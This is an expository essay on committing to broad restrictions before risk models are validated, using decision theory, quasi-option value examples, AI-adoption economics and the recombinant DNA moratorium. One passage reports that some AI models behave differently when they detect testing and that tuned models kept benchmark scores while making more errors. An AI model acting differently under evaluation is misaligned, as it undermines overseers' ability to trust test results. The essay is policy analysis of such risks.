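# Committing to sweeping policy measures before risk models are validated

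## Acting on a risk before its model has been tested

Governments restrict some technologies and activities to prevent a harm that has rarely or never been observed. They rely on a risk model, which describes how a hazard leads to harm and estimates how likely and how large the harm is. Officials sometimes have to decide while specialists still dispute the model and have little data to settle the dispute. If officials choose a sweeping measure, which restricts a whole class of activities or products and not only those shown to be harmful, they bind many people because of a model that may be wrong, but if they do nothing, they leave the public exposed to a harm that may be real. This problem arose with gene splicing in the 1970s and COVID-19 in 2020, and has arisen again with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

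### What a risk model contains, and how to test one

In a hypothetical case, salmon farmers along a coast start using a new chemical against sea lice, and a team of marine biologists warns that it could wipe out the local cod. The team estimates a 50% chance in any year that enough of the chemical escapes from the cages, a 20% chance that a current then carries it to the spawning ground, and a 10% chance that the dose there then kills the larvae. The chance of losing the cod is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1% a year. Losing the cod would cost $4 billion, so the expected loss is $40 million a year. The chemical saves the farmers $30 million a year, so on these figures a ban would save more than it costs.

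A rival team accepts every step except the last, where it thinks the figure is probably 1% rather than 10%. That lowers the expected loss to $4 million a year, and the ban then costs far more than it saves. The policy therefore depends on one number about fish larvae that neither team has measured.

Validation means testing a model's steps or predictions against data that its builders did not use, because a model tuned to past figures will reproduce them whether or not its mechanism is right. In the salmon case, much of this would be ordinary work, such as sampling water near the cages, tracking drifting buoys and studying larvae in tanks. The final prediction, the chance that the cod collapse, is harder to test. Suppose ten years pass without a collapse. The first team's model gave that outcome a chance of about 90%, and the rival's gave it about 99%, so it should hardly change anyone's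 view of which model is right. If the first team were right, an observer would have to watch for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

Models of rare harms are hard to validate for this reason. Models of unprecedented harms are harder still, because there is no past frequency to start from and perhaps no complete list of what could happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out decision theorists' terms for these states of knowledge. People face "risk" when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, "uncertainty" when they know the outcomes but have no meaningful or precise probabilities, and "ignorance" when they do not know all the outcomes. Until someone tests larvae in a tank, the biologists are closer to uncertainty than to risk, even though they have put the probability at 1%.

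AI adds a further difficulty because the test itself may mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in use. It cites an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Evidence is fairly solid for harms already under way, such as those from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

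### Two errors, and two things that may be hard to undo

An official facing a disputed model may restrict something that proves safe (a false positive) or fail to restrict something that proves harmful (a false negative). The terms come from statistics, where researchers by convention guard mainly against false positives, because a false claim distorts later work once it is accepted, while a real effect they miss may still be found later.

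Several of the philosophers whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys think regulators should not demand as much proof of harm as scientists do, since mistaking a dangerous substance for a safe one can be disastrous. Asbestos is the usual example. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Critics answer that officials who systematically discount reassuring evidence will end up with false beliefs about the world. Toxicologists already avoid this problem by acting on a default that they don't have to believe. To set a limit for people, they take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100. They can use this factor until better data arrive without believing that humans are a hundred times more sensitive than rats.

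How much harm an error does depends heavily on reversibility, meaning how fully, quickly and cheaply people can undo it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. His *Irreversibility* (2010) separates two more useful meanings. The first concerns flexibility, and economists use a related measure, quasi-option value, for the expected gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. The second concerns the loss of something unique. A vanished cod stock could count under both. Bengio and colleagues raise the AI example of open-weight models, which nobody can recall once the developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download.

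Policies can also be hard to undo, which is a separate judgement. Even a measure that is temporary in law can last a long time in practice. Parliament could repeal a ban on the lice chemical in an afternoon, but by then the manufacturer may have closed, some farms may have gone under, and the makers of rival products will have a stake in keeping the ban. Nobody will have collected field data during the ban, because nobody was using the chemical.

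Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm. The dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess, and developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Their assessment makes no policy recommendations, and how much evidence a legislature should ask for is now the subject of a separate dispute over "evidence-based AI policy".

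Waiting for better evidence carries its own risks, even for someone who values evidence above all. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that when failures spread from one system to another, the case for forceful intervention may weaken as knowledge improves. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before the infection has spread, when officials know least. The claim that AI harms would spread this way itself comes from a risk model, and they present it only as a possibility.

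### The precautionary principle and its critics

The best-known legal answer to the dilemma is the precautionary principle, the doctrine that lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify postponing protection against serious harm. A precursor, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, guided German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. The version lawyers quote most often is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*: "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

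This weak version of the precautionary principle removes one excuse for inaction but leaves open what to do, and it applies only where the threat is grave and the remedy is worth its cost. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) thinks that no reasonable person could object to principles of this kind. He also finds them useful, because organised interests sometimes demand unambiguous proof of harm before they will accept any expense.

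Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The equally famous Wingspread statement of 1998, by around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, has no legal force. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious ones, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public. That need not mean proving absolute safety, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but the standard of proof the proponent must meet remains an open question. Having to show safety also gives a firm a reason to gather data, which it has a reason to avoid if its product stays legal until somebody proves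 harm.

Sunstein objects that the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost, "leads in no direction at all". In the case of the salmon farms, permitting the chemical might kill the cod, but banning it might let lice spread to wild salmon or send the farmers back to an older pesticide with its own dangers. Since every option carries a possible harm, a principle that forbids possible harms forbids every option, including doing nothing.

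Sunstein argues that many people find the precautionary principle helpful because they look at one risk and ignore the others. He attributes this to several habits of mind: people feel losses more than forgone gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, trust nature more than they should, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Governments are selective too. He cites research that found Europe more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

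Sachs (2011) defends the strong version of the precautionary principle as practical guidance for reforming American chemicals law, which he considers too weak to protect people. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose proposal the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, adds a consistency test that rules out any precaution the same version of the principle would also recommend against. Officials should then choose the cheapest of the remaining precautions. This directly addresses the objection that the principle leads to paralysis, but someone must still decide what levels of harm and knowledge should trigger action.

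The more common reply, which Sunstein himself makes, is to confine precaution to irreversible or catastrophic harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" by paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. For catastrophes, he recommends special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for this: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that impose costs now for benefits in the distant future, and there is a real difference between risk and uncertainty.

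Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, states the limits more exactly. He starts from the maximin rule, which tells a decision-maker to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is a poor one. Offered a choice between an option worth 7 or 6 and an option worth 15 or 5, maximin takes the first, even if the 5 has only one chance in a hundred. Gardiner therefore allows the rule only when four conditions hold:

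- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any security;
- the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum;
- the rejected options have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Confined like this, the precautionary principle no longer forbids everything, but someone still has to judge whether the threat is realistic, and experts usually disagree about that. Gardiner accepts this for climate change, where he thinks the real dispute is over whether the conditions hold. The same is true of AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They concede that there is no scientific consensus on its probability and rest their case on general agreement that it is above zero. Many imaginable disasters meet that standard, including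 some that a restriction might cause. Gardiner's second condition, that the potential gains matter little to those deciding, is also contestable here, since people who expect large medical or scientific gains from AI do care about them. Even if a government applies the principle only to catastrophes, it still has to find out which steps of the risk model hold up.

### From disclosure to a ban

Officials usually have options between a ban and doing nothing. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and even stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. The table ranks five measures by how much they commit a government.

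| Measure | What it demands | What the government commits itself to | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Firms report what they are doing and what has gone wrong | Little more than the view that the question deserves an answer | Adds data |
| Testing duties | Firms run set tests before or during use | The view that the tests measure something relevant | Adds data on the hazards that the tests cover |
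| Licensing | Nobody may proceed without approval | A standard of safety, staff to apply it, and responsibility for each approval | Adds data from applicants |
| Temporary suspension | The whole activity stops for a set period | The view that serious harm could come before the period ends | Halts field data, leaves time for other research |
| Ban | The whole activity stops with no end date | The view that the harm outweighs every benefit forgone | Halts field data indefinitely |

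The order is approximate. For example, a six-month suspension may bind a government less than a licensing agency with offices and a budget if the suspension has a firm sunset clause, meaning that it expires on a set date unless legislators renew it.

The last column matters when deciding how much evidence to require. The economist Alan Randall, also cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, holds that the likelier a remedy is to generate new evidence, the less evidence a government needs before adopting it. By that reasoning, disclosure is the easiest measure to justify, and it has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers for more transparency from frontier developers and for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". Bengio and colleagues list China, the European Union and the United States among the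 jurisdictions that have begun to introduce such measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but they consider it too early to judge how useful these are. However, if the feared harm is irreversible and could come from a single release, the report may arrive after the damage is done.

A government can also practise planned adaptation, which means writing into a measure a duty to gather evidence and revise the measure accordingly. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union and found that all could be amended, but none specified what information would trigger a change. They do not consider this necessarily a defect, because rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail. But the omission makes it harder to tell afterwards whether a government changed course because it had learned something.

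Hindsight causes trouble of another kind. A restriction on something that proved safe may have been a sound decision on the data of the day, and a government that did nothing and got away with it may have been reckless. To judge such decisions fairly, and to compare a moratorium on gene splicing with a bill to pause AI, it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. What did the risk model claim, in which steps and with what numbers?
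2. What data existed when the government or the scientists made the decision?
3. How easily could people have undone the harm, and how easily the measure?
4. Did anyone later revise the measure, and was the reason new evidence or something else, such as cost, a lawsuit or a change of government?

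## When to restrict now and when to wait for evidence

Economists have studied since the 1970s how much a decision-maker should give up to keep a choice open. Their usual example is wild land that a developer wants to build on. The government can refuse permission this year and grant it next year, but nobody can restore the wild land once it has been built on. Only refusal lets the government act on what it learns in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made it the same year. A calculation that compares only the average values of the land and the buildings leaves out the value of being able to act on new information, which is called quasi-option value.

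*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reports that the result holds for all-or-nothing choices and for projects whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. In those cases, an uncertain future, an irreversible step and the prospect of learning together favour delay, even if delay has a downside. The irreversible step might be building on wild land or permitting a risky technology. Delay in the case of a risky technology therefore means restricting it first.

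### Two periods, with the truth known after one

Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a new technology, and measures losses in billions of dollars. The example assumes that:

- the risk is either real, with probability p = 0.1, or not real at all;
- if it is real, one period of unrestricted activity does damage of 100, which nobody can undo;
- a restriction prevents all of the damage and costs 4 a period in lost benefits;
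- after period one the government learns the truth for certain and at no cost, whatever it did before;
- the government can lift a restriction at once and for nothing;
- the government minimises its expected loss and gives both periods equal weight;
- no other country's conduct affects the outcome.

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Permit from the start | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Restrict in both periods | 4 + 4 = 8 |
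| Restrict, then lift if the activity is safe | 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4 |

The last plan incurs a loss of 4 in period one and another 4 only if the risk turns out to be real. Restricting first therefore has a quasi-option value of 3.6, the difference between 8 and 4.4. Permitting first has no quasi-option value, because the damage has already happened by the time the government learns whether the risk is real.

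At a 10% risk, the government would restrict even if it expected to learn nothing, because restricting in both periods costs 8 and permitting costs 10. At 6%, the prospect of learning changes the decision. Permitting costs 6, which is less than restricting in both periods, but restricting first and lifting the restriction if that proves safe costs only 4.24. At 2%, the government should permit, because permitting costs 2 and restricting first costs 4.08. Quasi-option value is a reason to restrict, but other costs can outweigh it.

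### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

Policies can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two mistakes that a society uncertain about a pollutant might want to avoid. It could emit too much now and be unable to reverse the damage, or it could buy pollution-control equipment that turns out to be a waste. In an earlier model, Kolstad had found that faster learning calls for lower initial emissions if society can recover the cost of its policy. If at least part of the cost is sunk, or unrecoverable, faster learning could call for either lower or higher initial emissions.

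Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that the case for waiting can be strong. In his basic model, the harm done by each unit of pollution rises and falls at random, and society can make one permanent cut in emissions at a cost it will never recover. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society would make the cut as soon as the expected benefits matched the cost. Pindyck finds that it should wait until the harm reaches a higher level, and that the gap between the two levels widens as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no expected trend in the harm and a yearly volatility of 20%, his formula doubles the level that should trigger action. The kind of uncertainty also matters. Saphores and Carr study uncertainty about the environment itself and conclude that, when it is large enough, society should curb emissions immediately.

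In the worked example, a sunk policy cost can take the form of a restriction that stays in place, with probability s, after the government learns it was needless. The activity is safe with probability 0.9, and a needless second period of restriction adds a loss of 4, so the expected loss from restricting first rises from 4.4 to 4.4 + 3.6s. If s is 1, the expected loss is 8, the same as for a government that never learns, and the quasi-option value disappears.

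The same reasoning gives a break-even probability, the value of p at which restricting first and permitting cost the same:

100p = 4 + 4p + 4s(1 − p), so p = (4 + 4s)/(96 + 4s)

The government should restrict when p is above 4.2% if it always lifts needless restrictions (s = 0), above 6.1% if s = 0.5, and above 8% if it never lifts them (s = 1). Estimating how often restrictions outlast their reasons requires historical evidence.

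This helps when experts dispute p, because officials need to know only whether it is above or below the threshold. Suppose one adviser says 10% and another says 30%. Both figures are above 8%, so the government can restrict without settling the disagreement. If the advisers say 1% and 3%, it permits. If they say 6% and 30%, the answer depends on s, and the government may learn more by asking how it will end the restriction than by commissioning another estimate of the risk. The dispute over p has to be settled, or the estimates at least averaged, only if they fall on both sides of the threshold for every plausible s. Averaging is legitimate in this example because the expected losses rise linearly with p.

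The other inputs may be just as uncertain. With s = 0 and damage of D in place of 100, the break-even value is 4/(D − 4), which is 8.7% for damage of 50 and 0.4% for damage of 1,000. If the second period lasts ten times as long as the first, so that restriction costs 40 in it, the break-even value is 6.7% for a government that lifts needless restrictions and 44% for one that never does. Assuming periods of equal length therefore makes a restriction that is likely to stay in place look better than it should.

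In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock consider the case for "radical efforts to maximize optionality" overwhelmingly strong for anyone who believes transformative AI is possible. By the arithmetic here, keeping options open requires having a credible way to end the restriction as well as starting it early.

### Choosing how much to restrict

A ban is close to all-or-nothing, but governments often choose an amount, such as how much of a chemical a factory may release. When they do, expecting to learn more about the risk can justify less caution today.

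*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that consume a possibly toxic good whose effects build up over time. Both face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. People in that society can cut back later if the news is bad, which is a reason to consume freely now. But they will also consume more if the news is good, which makes the future risk larger as seen from today. A prudent person, in economics someone who saves more when future income becomes riskier, prepares for that by consuming less now.

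The two effects pull in opposite directions, and Gollier and colleagues show that learning leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For a utility function v, that means

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left side measures prudence, and the fraction in brackets measures absolute risk aversion. For the widely used utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, prudence at consumption x is (γ + 1)/x and absolute risk aversion is γ/x, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. At γ = 1, a 10% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and above 1 it is worth less to the rich person. A society with γ = 2 should therefore take fewer precautions now because it expects to learn. Adding the constraint that past consumption cannot be reversed hardly changes this result.

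Gollier and colleagues built on a more general test that Larry Epstein published in 1980. Better information makes future beliefs vary more, because a good study either alarms people or reassures them. If that variation raises the average future harm from consuming one more unit today, people should consume less today, and if it lowers the harm, they should consume more.

Researchers disagree about how often learning favours less caution. Narain and colleagues argue that the published conditions, including those of Gollier and colleagues, are sufficient for the Arrow–Fisher result but not necessary, so the result may hold even where those conditions fail. They regard the true exceptions as special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very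 unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The disagreement does not overturn the worked example, where the choice is all-or-nothing and the government cares only about expected losses. It matters more for rules on how fast a technology may spread.

### When evidence comes only from use

The government in the example learned the truth by waiting. Suppose instead that the only evidence comes from people using the technology. A government that bans the technology in period one learns nothing, restricts it again because 4 is less than 10, and loses 8 in total.

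It could release the technology to 20% of users. Assume that benefits and damage are both proportional to use, that this trial reveals the truth for certain, and that the government withdraws the technology from everyone if it proves dangerous. The expected loss has three parts:

- 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for restricting the other 80% of users in period one;
- 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the damage that the trial might do;
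- 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for a full restriction in period two if the risk is real.

The total is 5.6, which is better than for either the ban or full release. If a release of just 1% were certain to reveal the truth, the total would fall to 4.46.

The two best-known economic models of how fast society should adopt AI also differ on whether evidence comes from waiting or from use. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. With each year that passes without a disaster, the planner considers one less likely. A sector should switch once its immediate gain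 exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster happens.

Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median that AI experts gave for existential risk in a survey. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. By their formula, the chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption in this example because damage grows along with capability, while a short delay gives up little when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

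In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The remedies include taxes that vary by sector. Where such taxes are impractical, a government can do better than leaving firms alone by barring the technology only from the sectors where it could do most harm, until the risk looks low enough. Acemoglu and Lensman do not conclude that governments should ban the technology everywhere.

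In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harms at a fixed rate over time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and models learning from use instead. In his two-period model, harm can be detected only where people use AI, and the chance of detecting it equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place.

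Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also does damage of 4 per period if AI is harmful, for a net loss of 3. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 25%. Now suppose the planner can learn from use and withdraw AI after one period if it is harmful. At a 30% chance of harm, the expected value is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in period one and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 in period two, because the planner continues only if AI is safe. The total is positive, so adoption is worthwhile despite the small expected loss in period one, because the planner learns whether AI is harmful. This holds up to a 40% chance of harm.

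Gans then asks how the prospect of learning changes early adoption in four cases. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt on current evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| Source of evidence | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a pessimist, unless the risk looks too high |
| Time or laboratory work | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

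Irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious in both rows, so Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman on that point. They disagree about whether a society that holds back on adoption will still learn what it needs to know. Acemoglu and Lensman assume "for simplicity" that it will, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also concede that early adoption may help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

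Neither assumption suits every harm. Gans thinks laboratory learning works where a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as with medicines and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response. For example, a trial might show that AI demotivates students but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. Bengio and colleagues found a gap between pre-release tests and real use, which also supports Gans's view. But he is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he associates catastrophe with artificial general intelligence rather than the systems of his day. Learning through use does not help the victims of a catastrophe if the catastrophe itself is the first clear sign of danger.

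His detection rule also weakens the case for small trials. Under that rule, the 20% release in the worked example would reveal a real danger only 20% of the time. If nothing went wrong, the probability of danger would fall only from 10% to 8.2%. Releasing the technology to the remaining users would risk an expected loss of about 6.5, so the government would restrict everyone again at a cost of 4. The total is 3.2 + 2 + 4 = 9.2, which is worse than the ban. The 20% trial beats the ban only if it would reveal a real danger at least 68% of the time.

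In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, because they can reveal harms while the damage can still be limited. This works only if a small experiment reveals much more about harms than its share of users would suggest. Close monitoring might achieve this, as might choosing users among whom the harm would appear early.

Deliberate testing is another way to get evidence without wide exposure. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, using methods such as beta testing and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. After a trial, the regulator would release the system or withdraw it. A regulator may not know how developers learn about risks. For that situation, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024)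 find in *Robust Technology Regulation* that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard limit on experimentation, gives the best worst-case guarantee. This gives some support to capped trials when nobody knows which model of learning is right.

### Weak evidence, rival states and unlimited losses

Even when waiting produces evidence, it rarely produces certainty. In the original example, the government learns without anyone using the technology. Suppose that a year of study would detect a real danger with probability q and never raise a false alarm. If the government restricts first and lifts the restriction when the study finds nothing, its expected loss is 14 − 9.6q. That is less than the expected loss of 8 from restricting throughout only if q is above 62.5%. A weaker study would not help with this decision, because even a clean result would leave the danger too likely for the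 government to lift the restriction. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A government that restricts in order to learn should therefore be able to say which study would change its mind and how likely that study is to find a danger if there is one.

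The case for a national restriction is weaker if other countries carry on, because the restriction then prevents only part of the damage. With s = 0, the break-even probability rises from 4.2% to 8.7% if the restriction prevents half the damage, to 19% if it prevents a quarter, and to 67% if it prevents a tenth. Any loss from falling behind a rival would raise these figures further, and persuading other countries to follow would lower them. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or for a global pollution problem, even where the precautionary principle would be efficient.

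Rival countries that keep using a technology also produce evidence about its harms. If those harms stay where people use the technology, as they might with AI in schools, a cautious country can learn from its neighbours' experience while avoiding the damage. If the harms cross borders, the cautious country still gets the evidence but suffers the damage too.

Unlimited losses cause a deeper problem, because the break-even value 4/(D − 4) shrinks towards zero as D grows. For damage of a million it is 0.0004%, and no realistic study could push the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe below that. The government would restrict at the start and never find enough reassurance to lift the restrictions, so the prospect of learning more would no longer affect its decision. Any probability above zero, which is what Druzin and colleagues base their case for regulation on, would then justify a permanent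 ban. Opponents could cite an equally large loss from restricting AI, such as a pandemic that only advanced AI could have prevented, and the calculation would give no answer.

Acemoglu and Lensman must assume that the new technology grows more slowly than the rate at which society discounts the future, since otherwise its benefits would be infinite. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption in their main case falls to zero. They also treat a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor societies, and acknowledge that this matters. They cite work by the economist Charles Jones, in which the decision to use a technology that might cause extinction depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is an upper limit to how well off consumption can make them. If there is such a limit, faster growth can add only so much to welfare, and society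 has less reason to risk extinction for it. Tests of AI systems cannot settle either question, so two governments with the same evidence and the same estimate of p could reasonably make different choices.

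## The recombinant DNA moratorium and its relaxation, 1974–1982

By 1973 biologists could join a piece of DNA from one organism to DNA from another and put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied it every time it divided. Some of the biologists doing this work worried that they might create a new disease, and in 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Over the next eight years the American government turned that request into detailed rules and then relaxed most of them.

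### The feared pathway

The worry started in 1971 over a monkey virus called SV40. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join the virus's DNA to bacterial genes, and his student Janet Mertz was interested in growing the viral DNA in bacteria. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, because SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and the bacterium they would use, *Escherichia coli*, lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work with *E. coli* (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, during the later controversy.

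Berg then chaired the committee that made the concern public. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) described how new genes might spread from *E. coli* to people, animals, plants and other bacteria. The following year, in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) listed what nobody yet knew. Their risk model had four steps, and the evidence for them was very uneven.

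| Step | Evidence in 1974 and early 1975 |
|---|---|
| A bacterium takes up a foreign gene and copies it | Good. Toad DNA had replicated stably in *E. coli*, which also made the matching RNA |
| The bacterium escapes from the laboratory | Plausible. Researchers drew up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged tube, but had no good way to monitor escapes |
| It survives outside, or passes the gene to other bacteria | Thin. *E. coli* does exchange genes with other species, but scientists knew little about how laboratory strains fare in nature |
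| The gene makes people ill | Almost none. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect an animal with it |

Neither document put a probability on any step. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, which provided some indirect evidence about the last step. By 1973, the available information on several million recipients did not suggest any change in cancer rates. That was reassuring about the virus itself, but it did not show what might happen if bacteria carrying the virus's DNA multiplied in the gut.

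### A voluntary halt, then graded containment

The Berg letter asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Scientists could still put other animal DNA into bacteria, but the eleven signatories asked them to weigh such plans carefully. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines.

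The moratorium was voluntary. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them observed it. It lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume research.

By then they had a little more evidence about the third step. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British bacteriologists, presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked the members of a panel that had drafted strict rules to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. The panel members admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, a signatory of the 1974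 letter, now wanted the halt to end without the panel's restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

The participants agreed that most work could resume if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat, drink or smoke. The second also banned pipetting by mouth. The third required gloves, negative air pressure and bacteria less able to grow outside the laboratory. The fourth added air locks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. A few experiments remained off limits, including those using DNA from highly dangerous organisms or genes for toxins.

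The weakened bacteria at the upper levels were a new kind of safeguard that the scientists called biological containment. Berg and colleagues expected it to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", although they wanted researchers to test the weakened strains before relying on them. Biological containment allowed work to continue without settling whether the last step of the risk model could happen. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, making survival a thousand times less likely also makes disease a thousand times less likely, whatever the probability of the final step.

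Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the statement. The next day, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Guidelines, a city council and twelve bills

The NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They sorted experiments by level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and by how thoroughly the host bacteria had been weakened. At first they bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, former NIH director Fredrickson explains that the agency avoided the formal procedures of regulatory bodies because they would have made it harder to keep up with new information.

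Harvard's plans for a P3 laboratory brought the dispute to Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend P3 and P4 experiments for three months, and later extended the pause. A review board of local residents heard from scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with some safeguards beyond the NIH's. The council made those safeguards law in February 1977. Scientists quarrelled bitterly during the dispute. The Nobel laureate George Wald supported efforts to ban the research at both universities, and Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents", according to Time's *Doomsday*.

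Congress came close to regulating recombinant DNA research by statute. Members introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, with proposals ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. Two got through committee, but scientists lobbied hard against them and neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### Testing the pathway

The first important reassessment came in June 1977, without new animal experiments, when specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to pull together old and new information about the bacteria in use. They concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Fredrickson later regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had not consulted experts on infection, who understood this risk better. Anderson and Smith had brought some of the relevant evidence to Asilomar two years earlier, so some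 of the strictness of the 1976 guidelines came from consulting the wrong specialists rather than from a lack of data.

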